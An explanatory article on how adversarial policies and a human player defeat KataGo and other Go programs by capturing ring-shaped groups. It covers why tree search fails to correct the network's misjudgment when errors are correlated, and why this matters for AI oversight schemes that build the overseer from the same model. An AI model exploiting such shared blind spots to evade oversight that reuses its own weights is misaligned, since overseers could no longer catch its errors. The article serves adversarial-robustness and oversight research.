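# Shared blind spots between tree search and the network trained on it

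## How a Go program searches, learns from its search, and still loses to amateurs' tactics

The strongest Go programs choose moves using a neural network that judges a position in a single pass and a tree search that calls the network thousands of times to look ahead. The search also produces the network's training data. Developers let the program play against itself, record which moves the search ranked highest, and train the network to rank the same moves highest without searching. DeepMind's AlphaZero made this method famous in 2017. KataGo, an open-source program by David Wu, follows it and was the strongest publicly available Go program at the time of the events described below.

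Go programs that learn from their own search play far better than any human professional, but from 2022 researchers showed that one of them, KataGo, loses to a manoeuvre that a casual club player would see coming. The program lets a large ring-shaped group of its own stones die when an ordinary move would save it, and a longer search often fails to find that move. A blind spot is a class of inputs on which a system is confidently and systematically wrong. This one is odd because it appears both in the network and in the search meant to correct the network. The case has drawn attention outside Go because some proposals for supervising AI systems likewise build the overseer, the system whose judgments train or approve a model, out of that same model.

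### Stones, liberties and rings

Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. The opponent removes a liberty by placing a stone on it. When a group has no liberties left, the whole group comes off the board, so losing a big one can decide the game. A player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the rules that computer programs mostly use, each player then counts the points their stones occupy or surround, and White gets a few extra points for moving second.

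A group is alive if the opponent can never fill all its liberties. A group usually lives by having two eyes, which are separate empty spaces inside it. The opponent cannot fill both at once, and a stone placed in either one alone would have no liberties. A group without two eyes can still survive by capturing some of the stones around it or by linking up with a living group of its own colour. When two neighbouring groups of opposite colours both lack eyes, the players race to capture each other's group, and counting liberties shows who is ahead.

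A cyclic group is a group of stones that forms a closed loop around other stones. For example, a ring of black stones might surround a two-by-two block of white stones, with a wider band of white stones surrounding the ring. The ring does not have two eyes, so White can capture it by filling all the liberties along its inner and outer edges. Black can escape by capturing the block, capturing part of the outer band, or connecting to another black group through a gap in the band. Human players count a ring's liberties the same way they count a line's.

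*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) describes a game in which KataGo, as Black, lost such a ring. White was an adversary, a program that the researchers had trained only to beat KataGo. White opened poorly, and KataGo's estimate of its own winning chances passed 90% before move 10. On move 20 White started to build a square block of four stones that looked dead by normal standards. From move 74, over more than a hundred moves, White surrounded the black stones that enclosed the block. Until move 189 KataGo could have saved the ring with a straightforward move and won by a huge margin. The Go expert on the team thought that someone who had played for only a few months might have found that move. KataGo played elsewhere, White closed the trap, and the remaining 109 moves did not change the result.

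### The network and the search

KataGo's network takes in the board, the recent moves and the rules in use. Its policy head assigns a probability to each possible next move, and its value head estimates the chance of winning. Wu (2019) added further outputs in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, mainly to speed up training. One of them predicts which player will own each point of the board at the end of the game.

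The network is a strong player even by itself. Wang and colleagues estimate that the version they attacked plays at the level of a weak professional when it simply follows the policy head. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) lifts it well beyond that. The search begins with the current position and grows a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. Each pass down the tree is a visit, and it goes as follows:

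1. Starting from the current position, the search walks down the tree. At each position it picks a move by a formula that favours moves with good results so far, and moves that the policy head rates highly but the search has rarely tried.
2. The walk stops when it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, and the search adds that position.
3. The network evaluates the new position. The value head's estimate then enters the running average of every position along the path.

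After a set number of visits, the program chooses its move based on how often the search visited each candidate. The search uses a real result instead of the value head's estimate only when a walk reaches the end of the game. Games on a full-size board commonly last more than 200 moves, so a search from the middle of a game seldom gets that far.

Wang and colleagues estimate that this version of KataGo surpasses the best humans with only about 128 visits per move. At 512 visits, they put it more than 600 Elo points above the top-ranked player, which corresponds to winning about 97 games in 100. The estimate links results from many matches between different programs and assumes that a player who beats a stronger opponent will also beat a weaker one. This assumption works well in ordinary play but fails for the adversary, which beats KataGo and loses to human beginners.

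### How the search trains the network

Training starts from random parameters. The program plays both sides of a game and runs a search before each move. For each position that it keeps, it stores how the search spread its visits over the possible moves and, once the game is over, who won. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, the paper that introduced AlphaZero, train the network on this record by minimising the following loss:

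l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

- z is the result of the game for the player to move: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win.
- v is the value head's forecast of that result, on the same scale.
- π is a list of probabilities, one per move, that the search derived from its visits.
- p is the policy head's list of probabilities for the same moves. The expression πᵀ log p multiplies each search probability by the logarithm of the network's probability for that move and adds up the products.
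- θ stands for all the adjustable parameters of the network. The constant c sets how strongly the last term keeps them small, which is a common guard against overfitting.

These invented numbers illustrate the two main terms. Suppose the value head predicts 0.9 and the player goes on to win. The first term is then (1 − 0.9)², or 0.01. If the player loses, it is (−1 − 0.9)², or 3.61, and training pushes the prediction down hard. For the policy head, suppose the search gave three moves probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while the network gave them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The second term is then about 0.89. It reaches its minimum, about 0.80, when the network's probabilities equal those of the search, whether or not the search's top move was good.

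The policy head's training target comes from a search that itself relied on the network, while the value head's target is the result of the game, which the rules of Go determine. But the program played that game against itself, so the result provides evidence only about the kinds of position that self-play reaches.

KataGo keeps this scheme with some changes. Its value term uses a logarithmic penalty instead of the squared one. Wu also varies the depth of the search. In the main run of 2019, about a quarter of the turns got a full search of 600 visits, later raised to 1,000, and the other turns got 100, later raised to 200. Only the fully searched turns became training data. Each game yields a single win or loss, so training the value head takes many games, and quick searches let KataGo play more of them with the same compute. Training the policy head takes deep searches because, as Wu notes,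 the result of a shallow search usually stays close to the policy head's original probabilities, which leaves little to learn. KataGo also mixes random noise into those probabilities at the start of each full search to turn up unexpected moves.

Wu's run produced 4.2 million games in 19 days. Wang and colleagues attacked a much later network, trained on about 57 million self-play games.

### Search as amplifier, training as distillation

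The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw this loop as a model for training AI systems on tasks where no one can write down the right reward. His blog post *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017, republished in 2019) discusses AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor, which trained in nearly the same way. He describes two alternating steps. Amplification calls a fast, weak model many times and combines its answers into a better one. Distillation trains the fast model to give that better answer directly. Amplifying the improved model then yields a still better answer, which becomes the fast model's next training target.

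In Go, the tree search is the amplifier, and the network trained on its results is the distilled network. Christiano hoped to replace the search with a question-answering model that splits a hard question into parts and answers each part with a fresh call to itself. The model would then learn to produce the combined answer in one step. If the amplifying step made the model more capable while preserving its good intentions, repeating the loop could produce a very capable system that still had them. Christiano thought that letting a well-meaning model think for longer might preserve its intentions, but he did not think that tree search in pursuit of a simple goal in the real world would.

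Christiano describes the loop as converging on a fixed point of the amplifier. In Go, this means that running the search no longer changes the policy head's preferences. This can happen because the network plays well or, for some class of positions, because the search repeats the network's own mistake.

How likely that is depends on where real game results enter, and the word "rollout" in Christiano's post has caused a dispute on this point. Christiano adds that, strictly, the model consists of both heads together, and that the amplifier is the tree search plus a "rollout" to see who wins. In computer Go, a rollout normally means a fast game that the program plays to the end, with quickly chosen moves, from a position inside the search tree. Earlier versions of AlphaGo used these rollouts to check the search's judgments against finished games, but AlphaGo Zero's search evaluates new positions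 with the network alone. On a more charitable reading, the rollout is the self-play game itself, which is an unusual use of the word but fits the loss function rather well. Each head needs a better training target than its own current output, and the search supplies one for the policy head while the finished game supplies one for the value head.

During training, the network receives the actual result of each game as z. When the program chooses a move during a game, the search relies almost entirely on the value head to estimate who is winning.

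Even so, Go is a favourable case for the scheme. In the discussion under Christiano's post, one commenter pointed out that somebody eventually wins the game, which keeps the policy from drifting away from reality altogether. Someone agreed in reply that AlphaGo Zero is in this sense better grounded than iterated amplification in general. Even a game of random moves has a winner. A model that answers open-ended questions by consulting copies of itself has no such result to correct it, so it has less protection against blind spots, which can survive even in Go, where the rules are exact and every game has a true result.

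### A person plays the attack

The weakness survived, and a person can exploit it without a computer. Wang and colleagues had first trained an adversary that won by a simpler trick, luring KataGo into passing while it was behind on the board. A hard-coded rule against early passing defeated that adversary completely. They then trained a new adversary against KataGo with the rule in place, and it learned the ring attack. The new adversary won the great majority of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but ranked at about the level of a novice over more than 2,300 games on KGS, a public Go server.

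Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among the authors, studied the adversary's games and then carried out the attack unaided. The attacker sets up a small group for the program to surround, then surrounds the resulting ring and makes its capture certain before the program defends. Meanwhile, the attacker has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game.

Pelrine beat both KataGo and Leela Zero, another open-source program of the AlphaZero type, with each searching 100,000 visits per move. On KGS, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo-based bot that had no connection with the authors and was the strongest on the server at the time. Pelrine then gave this bot head starts of three, five and nine extra stones and won each time. With nine stones, according to Wang and colleagues, a human professional would win virtually every game against any opponent, human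 or machine. The four games that they illustrate follow much the same timetable:

| Opponent | Inner group or frame in place | Ring surrounded | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 100,000 visits | move 36 | move 122 | resigned by move 210 |
| Leela Zero, 100,000 visits | move 61 | move 156 | resigned by move 199 |
| JBXKata005, even game | move 41 | move 133 | ring lost by move 237 |
| JBXKata005, nine-stone handicap | move 38 | move 141 | resigned by move 227 |

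At move 95 of Pelrine's game against KataGo, closing the ring was the program's best move, so forming a ring is not necessarily a blunder. The program blunders later, when the ring is in danger and it plays elsewhere. In the nine-stone game, the white encirclement still had many gaps at move 141, and the bot could easily have made its group safe or captured key white stones.

The KGS score is good evidence that the attack works reliably against one strong bot. The wins at 100,000 visits show that even that much search can fail, but they are weak evidence of how often it does. Other players have repeated the attack against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai, so a defect peculiar to one set of network parameters is an unlikely explanation. KataGo's developer began training it on positions like those in the attack in December 2022, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024)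 reports that a retrained adversary could still beat KataGo's May 2024 network with a ring.

KataGo used 100,000 visits per move, several hundred times more than it needs to outplay the best professionals. It is puzzling that so much search missed a defence that a beginner might have found.

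## How the network misjudges a cyclic group

KataGo's search relies on its network's evaluations, which were very wrong in the lost games. Wang and colleagues logged KataGo's predicted chance of winning at every turn. It typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and then collapsed, often just one move before the ring was captured. With search switched off, KataGo lost all 1,048 test games to the ring attack, so the fault is already present in the network's raw output.

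### Adding up liberties one neighbour at a time

KataGo's network is convolutional. It represents the board as a stack of grids called channels, each holding one number per intersection. Every layer recalculates the numbers at a point from the previous layer's numbers at that point and the eight points around it. In a 2023 comment on the forum LessWrong, Wu compared this to a game of telephone. Information moves one space per layer, so it takes many layers to cross the board.

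The safety of a large group depends on liberties that may be far apart, so the network needs a way to add them up. Wu supposes that it uses a few channels to pass running totals along connected stones, but not through enemy stones. For example, a stone in an east–west line might have one liberty of its own, to the north. If a total of 3 arrived from the east, the network would add the stone's own liberty and send 4 west. If a total of 1 arrived from the west, it would send 2 east. The group's full count at this stone would be the stone's own liberty plus the two incoming totals, 1 + 3 + 1 = 5.

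This method is correct for a tree, which is a group that never closes on itself, such as a straight line or a branching shape. Only one route joins any two stones in a tree, so each liberty is counted once. A ring has two routes between any two stones, and a total passed from stone to stone around it never reaches an end.

A small invented ring shows the effect. Sixteen black stones form the border of a five-by-five square. Inside are seven white stones and two empty points, and White has occupied all but four of the points that touch the ring from outside. The ring therefore has six liberties. Number the stones clockwise from 1 in the top left corner, and let stones 3, 4, 7, 11, 12 and 15 have one liberty each. Stone 1 has none, so the network's count there is just the sum of the totals that arrive from its two neighbours:

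| Layers passed | Total arriving from stone 2 | Total arriving from stone 16 | Count at stone 1 | True count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 16 (one circuit) | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| 32 (two circuits) | 12 | 12 | 24 | 6 |

The count is correct after seven layers, but the totals keep moving around the ring. After one full circuit, each total includes every liberty on the ring, which doubles the count. After two circuits, the network counts 24 liberties, so the group appears to be in no danger.

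If a white stone replaces stone 9, in the bottom right corner, the ring becomes a bent line of fifteen stones, because the black stones on either side of the corner touch only diagonally, which does not connect them. The white stones inside are still shut in, and Black still has six liberties. The totals now stop at the two ends of the line, and the count at stone 1 stays at 6 however many layers follow.

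A trained network would not do this sum so neatly, because training adjusts each layer's step separately. To count a ring's liberties correctly, it would have to record with each total where the liberties came from or which part of the ring it had already covered. Wu argues that this takes more of the network's capacity and is harder to learn, and that it seldom helps because large rings in danger are rare in the training games. Tiny rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, cause no trouble because a few layers can cover the whole shape and it appears constantly.

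### How far the hypothesis goes

Wu was more than 70% confident that convolutions together with scarce data are the main reason for the failure, even if the details of the arithmetic above turn out differently.

Wang and colleagues point out that a hand-written routine in KataGo already gives the network liberty counts as inputs, which makes its error puzzling. The inputs listed in KataGo's original 2019 paper may explain it, because they only flag stones whose group has one, two or three liberties. The ring in the example has six, so no flag would appear and the network would have to rely on its own estimate. This would also fit the late collapse of the forecast, since a correct flag appears only when the group is nearly out of liberties. KataGo's network also uses global pooling, which gives every point some summaries of the whole board. Some information can therefore cross the board without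 being relayed from neighbour to neighbour, but these summaries do not show which stones are connected.

A commenter in the same discussion also doubted that rings fully explained the failures, because KataGo handles simpler life-and-death problems in which a group has interior liberties. Wu replied that this supports the hypothesis, because if the program handles interior liberties when there is no large ring and consistently fails when there is one, the ring must be what matters.

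His main evidence is a comparison of edited positions. KataGo misjudges a group that surrounds enemy stones and links back to itself. It judges the group correctly when a diagonal cut, like the one at stone 9, means the group still confines the enemy stones but no longer links back to itself. This holds whether the liberties lie outside the group or between it and the enemy stones inside.

The comparison is convincing evidence that a closed loop triggers the error, though Wu doesn't report how many positions he tried. It is weaker evidence that the network counts liberties twice, because a network that had learned to treat any closed loop as a sign of eyes, and hence of life, would fail and recover on the same positions. One way to distinguish the two explanations would be to add liberties one at a time and measure whether each raises the network's estimate of safety more on a closed ring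 than on a cut one.

### Inside the network

Wang and colleagues ran a more controlled version of this comparison without search and recorded what happened inside the network. They built pairs of positions that differ by one or two stones, so that the ring is complete in one position and broken or still open in the other. The difference doesn't affect any group's liberties, whether any group lives or dies, or the best next moves, and it changes the score by at most one point. Many versions of KataGo still evaluate the two boards very differently in the first two pairs below.

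The researchers then compared the activations, the numbers that each layer computes, across the two boards. In layer 26 of about 40, two or three of the 256 channels stood out because their values differed over the whole board. Earlier layers showed no comparable pattern. The two clearest channels are labeled M4 and K15.

| Pair of positions | Change | State of the ring group | Channels M4 and K15 |
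|---|---|---|---|
| Built by hand, few moves available | colours of two stones swapped | dead | clear difference |
| From a game between a human and KataGo | colour of one stone swapped | dead | clear difference |
| Adapted from a game against the adversary | one stone moved by one point | alive | visible but fainter difference |
| Control, from the same game | latest move changed, ring already broken in both | no ring | nothing unusual |

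The control is needed because any change to a board alters some activations. The two channels reacted to closing the ring but not to an irrelevant move.

In a second comparison, the researchers gave the position from the human's game to both the version of KataGo they had attacked and a later version that had trained on ring positions from the attack. The same channels in layer 26 again differed most. Training against the attack had thus affected much the same part of the network as breaking the ring did.

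Wang and colleagues warn that these channels may not be the root cause. When they compared nine successive versions of KataGo, the versions trained on ring positions hardly differed from the rest up to about layer 11. The difference became pronounced around layer 16 and especially at layers 21 and 22. Something had therefore already changed before layer 26, and the two channels may be where its effects show most strongly.

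The study is consistent with Wu's account, but also with others. Double counting should take effect in the later layers, because totals need many layers to travel round a large ring, but any other judgment that depends on the shape of a whole group should also take effect late. The researchers did not alter the two channels to see whether the network's judgment of the ring changed, though they suggest doing so. In the LessWrong discussion, Haoxing Du, who had studied Leela Zero's policy head, mentioned a team that looked into a problem related to liberty counting and did not get very far. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have traced the ring error further, so double counting remains a plausible explanation that nobody has observed directly.

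### A program without convolutions

If the fault comes from passing information between neighbours, a transformer might avoid it. A transformer divides the board into small patches, and in every layer each patch can draw directly on any other, however distant. Wu said in 2023 that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better and knew of nobody who had tried one in Go.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* describes a version of KataGo in which a vision transformer, a transformer designed for images, replaces everything between the inputs and the output heads. It works on patches of two by two points. The researchers trained it from scratch in three stages, with 4, 8 and finally 16 layers. Each larger network first learned from the smaller ones' games and then played against itself. The training data contained no games by convolutional programs, so the transformer could not have picked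 up the error by imitating them.

The resulting program was strong but learned more slowly than a convolutional one. The researchers estimate that at 65,536 visits per move it plays slightly above the highest human rating on record. It also won two of three games against professionals, which *Vision transformer* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) annotates.

The transformer still misjudged rings. The original adversary, without any retraining, beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. That rate is low, but the adversary plays at a novice level and should lose every game against a program this strong. The researchers then fine-tuned the adversary by training it further against the transformer. The new adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits, again by capturing rings. Kellin Pelrine also beat the transformer by capturing a ring, at the same number of visits and without a computer's help.

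The fine-tuned adversary still beat the transformer on 13-by-13 boards, and the transformer misjudged a hand-built ring on an 11-by-11 board at 512 visits. These results count against the explanation that sixteen layers are too few to take in a ring that spans a large board, because the transformer should then do much better on small boards.

A ten-block convolutional network, trained as a control with much the same self-play settings, was also highly vulnerable to the adversary that had trained against the transformer, so that adversary was not exploiting a weakness specific to transformers. The control became vulnerable to the original adversary at a lower playing strength than the transformer did, which suggests that transformers are at best marginally more robust. Both networks became vulnerable early in training, and their vulnerability grew as they became stronger.

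*Vision transformer* concludes that the result rules out convolutions as the root cause. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* is a little more guarded and leaves open that a much deeper transformer, or some other design, would solve the problem. The experiment shows that a network can have the flaw without convolutions, but convolutions may still contribute to it. Double counting also remains a possible explanation, because a transformer can learn to pass totals between neighbouring patches if that is the easiest rule that works in nearly every game. The result does remove the reason for expecting this error from convolutional networks in particular. It does not affect the other half of Wu's explanation, the scarcity of rings in the training games.

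### A hybrid trained on human games

Architecture seems to have some influence. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024), by a Taiwanese team that does not include KataGo's developer, compares two ten-block networks. One was purely convolutional, and the other, ResTNet, had transformer blocks in three of the ten positions. Both learned from the same million games by strong amateurs on the Go server Tygem, without self-play.

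The team took 24 games in which the adversary had captured a ring from KataGo and measured how well each network predicted the final owner of the stones. Predictions run from −1 for White to +1 for Black and are scored by their average squared error. The convolutional network scored 2.58 and the hybrid 1.07. A network that predicted 0 everywhere would score 1. The convolutional network did much worse than this baseline, as one would expect if it was confidently wrong, while the hybrid did about as well as the baseline on average.

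Each network then played the adversary 720 times, 30 times from each of 24 openings in which a ring was already on the board. The adversary beat the convolutional network in 70.44% of games and the hybrid in 23.91%. The hybrid also did better than the convolutional network on ladders, which are long zigzag chases across the board that involve no ring. A small predictor added to read each network's internal activations could tell whether the fleeing stones escape in 80.01% of cases for the hybrid and 59.15% for the convolutional network. Transformer blocks therefore seem to help with long-range patterns in general.

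These figures do not show that the hybrid is robust, because Ju and colleagues did not retrain the adversary against their network. The pure transformer also lost few games to the unretrained adversary, but it lost most of them once the adversary could adapt. The two sets of games are not directly comparable, because the hybrid started from positions with a ring in place and the transformer started from an empty board, but the hybrid still needs to be tested against a retrained adversary.

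Because transformers are vulnerable too, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* names self-play as a likely remaining cause. A program that plays only itself may settle into a way of assessing groups that it never has to revise. But the convolutional network in this study never played itself and still misjudged rings badly, so self-play cannot be necessary for the error, though it may well make it worse. Large rings in danger are also rare in human games. Wu notes that in top professional play a notable case comes up only every few years and usually makes the Go news.

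### The same error in other programs

Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo are also convolutional programs, each with its own network parameters. Wang and colleagues tested the KataGo-trained adversary against both without further training. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. Leela Zero was searching up to 40,000 visits per move and ELF OpenGo 80,000, and even the best human players almost never win against them at these settings.

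The adversary was at a disadvantage in these games because it predicts its opponent's replies with a copy of KataGo's network, and those predictions were often wrong against a different program. The percentages therefore measure how well one attack carries over, and they understate how much of the misjudgment the programs share. Wu tested the misjudgment directly by setting up positions by hand in Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another independent program of the same type. All three massively misjudged rings, just as KataGo did. He suggests that some programs may happen to avoid the moves that lead to a ring because of their style, but that the adversary's specialisation on KataGo probably explains more of the gap in win rates. Pelrine's win against Leela Zero supports this, since a person can adjust the attack to the opponent.

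### Shared weights and shared training

Two systems, or two calls to one system, have correlated errors when they fail on the same inputs more often than they would by chance. Suppose two programs each misjudge one position in a hundred. If their errors are independent, both are wrong about only one position in ten thousand, so comparing their judgments exposes nearly every mistake. If they misjudge the same positions, the comparison exposes none. The Go results show that errors can coincide for two reasons.

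One reason KataGo's search can share its network's blind spots is that the network evaluates thousands of positions during a search using the same weights, or learned parameters. If those weights overrate a cyclic group, they will tend to overrate it in every position where it appears, so the extra evaluations are not independent checks.

The other is a common way of training. Leela Zero and the vision transformer share no weights with KataGo, yet they overrate rings too, because they learned by a similar procedure from games with a similar gap. Another example is the flying dagger, a complicated corner opening that earlier Go programs also misplayed. The transformer's one loss to a professional began with this opening. KataGo's developer had corrected the weakness in KataGo with hand-made training positions, but the transformer's training left these out, and according to *Vision transformer*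 the old weakness seems to have emerged again.

The details of the error vary more between programs with separate weights. An attack tuned to KataGo wins over 97% of games against it at 4,096 visits but only a few per cent against related programs. Even between KataGo networks, an attack transfers only partly. When Wang and colleagues retrained their adversary to beat a newer KataGo network, its win rate against the old one dropped from 97.3% to 55.8%. A second program with its own weights would therefore have stopped most of the wins the adversary gets without retraining. It would have been far less useful for checking KataGo's evaluation of a cyclic group. Leela Zero, for example, made the same mistake in Wu's test positions.

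## How tree search passes the network's error to the chosen move

KataGo's network rates a doomed ring as safe. A search could in principle expose the mistake by playing on until the ring is captured, but it uses the same network to choose which moves to try and to evaluate the resulting positions. The calculation made at each visit explains how the mistake can persist through a million visits.

### A visit in detail

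At each position s on the way down the tree, a visit follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c P(s,a) √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

- Q(s,a) is the average of the evaluations that earlier visits collected after playing a. Here it runs from 0 (the program loses) to 1 (the program wins).
- P(s,a), called the prior, is the policy head's probability for a.
- N(s) counts the visits that have passed through s, and N(s,a) counts those that continued with a.
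- c is a constant that sets how much the search explores.

The term after the plus sign is an exploration bonus, which is large for moves with a high prior and shrinks each time the search tries them. On the opponent's turns, the search follows the move with the lowest Q minus bonus, because the opponent wants the program to lose. An untried move has no average. According to a review of the algorithm by Wang and colleagues, KataGo and Leela Zero give it the average of its parent position, minus a penalty that grows as the search covers more of the likely moves.

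At a new position, the policy head supplies priors for the next moves, and the value head supplies an estimate V of the program's chance of winning. The search then updates the averages along the path, a step known as backup. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2024), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, write it in this form:

Q ← (N·Q + V) / (N + 1), then N ← N + 1

Suppose that 99 visits to a position have averaged 0.98 and the hundredth returns 0.02. The new average is (99 × 0.98 + 0.02) / 100, or about 0.97. A single very low result hardly changes the average, so it matters only if it leads later visits into the same line of play.

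Tree search uses the network's prior to choose which moves to explore and its value estimates to evaluate the resulting positions. A blind spot in the value head can therefore make the search reject the right move even after exploring it.

Suppose it is the victim's turn, the ring needs a defence, and the defending move has a prior of 0.01. If every move has an estimated value of 0.98, only the bonus separates them, and the next visit goes to the move with the largest P/(1 + N). Visits then settle in proportion to the priors, so after 10,000 visits the search has tried the defence about 100 times. The search still doesn't favour the defence, a move a beginner would find, because the value head rates the ring as safe with or without the extra stone. If the defence looks slightly wasteful, with a value of 0.97 against 0.98 for a rival move with a prior of 0.5, then with c = 1 it gets only about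 50 of the 10,000 visits.

### What the rules decide

The search does not get all its information from the network. Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero perfect knowledge of the rules, which its search uses to work out the position after each move and to score finished games.

If a line in the tree fills the ring's last liberty, the ring is captured and removed from the board. The value head evaluates the resulting position correctly, because the ring is gone and the loss of such a huge group is easy to detect. At every earlier position in that line, the ring is still on the board and the evaluation is still wrong.

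Search corrects the network's error more easily when the rules settle the question quickly, as in the first attack by Wang and colleagues, which tricked KataGo into passing while behind. That adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, but only 15% against KataGo with eight visits per move. Two passes end the game, so the search only has to follow KataGo's pass with the opponent's to reach the official score. A slower version of the adversary, which simulated KataGo's search inside its own, still won 88% against KataGo with eight visits.

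The search has no such shortcut against the ring attack. In the game described earlier, more than a hundred moves followed the last chance to save the ring. The capture is much closer than the end of the game, but the search can reach it only through positions that the network misjudges.

### Why averaging leaves a shared error in place

Silver and colleagues argued that search should correct the network's occasional false estimates, because MCTS averages over many estimates and the errors "tend to cancel out" in a large subtree. They contrasted this with alpha-beta search, the standard method in chess programs. Alpha-beta computes a minimax value, the best outcome a player can guarantee against the opponent's best moves, and skips branches that cannot change that value. It can carry the largest error in a subtree up to the top.

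The argument holds if the errors are independent. Let n evaluations each have an error with variance σ², and let r be the correlation between any two errors. At r = 0, one error is no help in predicting another, and at r = 1 they are all identical. The variance of the sum of the errors is nσ² plus n(n − 1)rσ² for the pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average:

σ² (r + (1 − r)/n)

More evaluations shrink only the part containing n. The rest, σ²r, remains however long the search runs. With σ = 0.3 on the scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of the average is as follows:

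| Number of evaluations | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 0.095 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.099 | 0.27 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003 | 0.095 | 0.27 |

When the correlation r between evaluation errors is 0.8, averaging a million evaluations reduces the error no more than averaging 1.25 independent ones would, since 1/0.8 = 1.25. Even when r is 0.1, the limit is ten independent evaluations.

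The correlation of 0.8 is invented, but the real correlation is probably high in a ring position, because the same weights evaluate every board in the tree and nearly all of those boards contain the ring.

The formula is only an illustration, because it weights every evaluation equally and MCTS does not. The search returns more often to moves that have done well for the side to play. This gives more weight to overly optimistic evaluations on the victim's turns, and to evaluations that are bad for the victim on the adversary's turns. The latter helps if the network correctly evaluates even a few of the positions as dangerous. MCTS can therefore correct some errors that simple averaging would not, provided that the search can reach positions the network evaluates differently.

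Some programs average over different views of the same board. AlphaGo Zero rotated or reflected each position at random before evaluating it, which evens out errors tied to one orientation. KataGo does something similar for the policy head's probabilities at the current position. The technique does not correct this error, because a ring is still a ring after any rotation or reflection.

### A toy tree

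To estimate how long the search takes to reach a board without the ring, suppose that the victim plays Black and that the network values every position before the capture at 0.98 for Black. Suppose also that one sequence of k moves, counting both sides, leads to the capture, and that each of these moves has a prior of 0.1.

Since all the positions read the same, visits divide in proportion to the priors. A tenth of them follow the first move of the sequence, a tenth of those follow the second, and so on. A search of N visits therefore reaches the capture about N × 0.1ᵏ times:

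| Visits per move | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 6 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 6 | 0.06 | 0.0006 | 0.000006 |
| 4,096 | 41 | 0.4 | 0.004 | 0.00004 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 10,000,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 |

Searching one move deeper takes ten times as many visits. With a million visits, the search reaches the capture about 100 times if it is four moves away. If it is eight moves away, the search would need 100 million visits to reach it even once.

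Once a visit reaches the capture, the assessment changes quickly. Suppose 100 visits have passed through the position just before it, all valued at 0.98, and the next visit tries the capture and gets 0.02. It is White's turn there, so the capture now looks much better than the other moves, and their exploration bonuses are too small to make up the gap of 0.96. Nearly all later visits follow the capture. After 100 of them the position's average is 0.5, and after 900 it is about 0.12.

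The search then has to pass the result of the capture up the tree. One move earlier, it is Black's turn, and the move that allowed the capture now looks terrible, so the search switches to Black's other moves. Each of those keeps its 0.98 rating until the search finds a capture after it too. A move that really saves the ring keeps its high rating, but it stands out only once the ratings of the others have fallen.

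The capture also gets closer as the game goes on, and each move played towards it multiplies the visits that reach it by ten. A million-visit search gives 0.01 visits to a capture eight moves away, but ten visits three moves later. The program's confidence can therefore collapse within a few moves, even though nothing surprising has happened on the board. Whether the search finds the capture in time depends on how many moves before the capture the last defence was available.

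KataGo's forecasts in the lost games show this kind of collapse. In a randomly selected game that Wang and colleagues plotted, the forecast changed suddenly several times between moves 248 and 272, while the players were fighting a ko, a contest in which they take turns recapturing a single stone. Perhaps some of KataGo's searches reached a decisive capture while others narrowly missed it, though the forecasts alone cannot confirm that.

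The toy tree is simplified. In a real search, the network's evaluations vary from position to position, and even a small dip can attract visits. Different orders of the same moves can lead to the same capture, and Black can lose the ring by playing almost anywhere else, so a real search has many more ways to find the capture. But the policy head may give much less than 0.1 to a move that fills a liberty of a group it treats as alive. At a prior of 0.01 per move, a million visits reach a capture four moves away only 0.01 times. At 0.5 per move, they reach one eight moves away about 3,900 times. The toy tree shows that visits fall exponentially with depth, but it can't be used to predict the depth at which KataGo fails.

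Searching without priors wouldn't solve the problem. A position in the middle of a game has about 200 legal moves, so examining every sequence of four moves would mean examining about 1.6 billion positions. With a prior, the search can go deep because it skips nearly all of these sequences, which works as long as the skipped ones don't matter.

In theory the search still eventually tries every move with a prior above zero, because a neglected move's bonus keeps growing with √N(s). UCT (Upper Confidence bounds applied to Trees) is an earlier form of MCTS without a policy head. As Nguyen and Ramanujan recount, Kocsis and Szepesvári proved in 2006 that UCT identifies the best move as the number of visits grows without limit, but Coquelin and Munos showed a year later that in the worst case the time it needs can grow faster than exponentially with the depth of the tree.

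### Search traps in chess

Researchers knew well before the ring attack that this family of searches can miss a short path to a loss. *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) investigates why UCT did well in Go and badly in chess. UCT's exploration bonus, c √(log N(s) / N(s,a)), depends only on visit counts.

A level-k search trap is a position from which the opponent can force a win in k moves. A player is at risk when an available move leads to such a position. An ordinary minimax search finds the trap by looking k + 1 moves ahead, however harmless the position appears.

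The team found that such traps were common in chess. They took 200 games between grandmasters and stopped each one after 15, 31, 47 and 63 moves, counting both sides' moves. After 47 moves, about 12% of the positions contained a trap of level 5 or less. In games with partly random moves, the same figure at this stage was as high as 15%.

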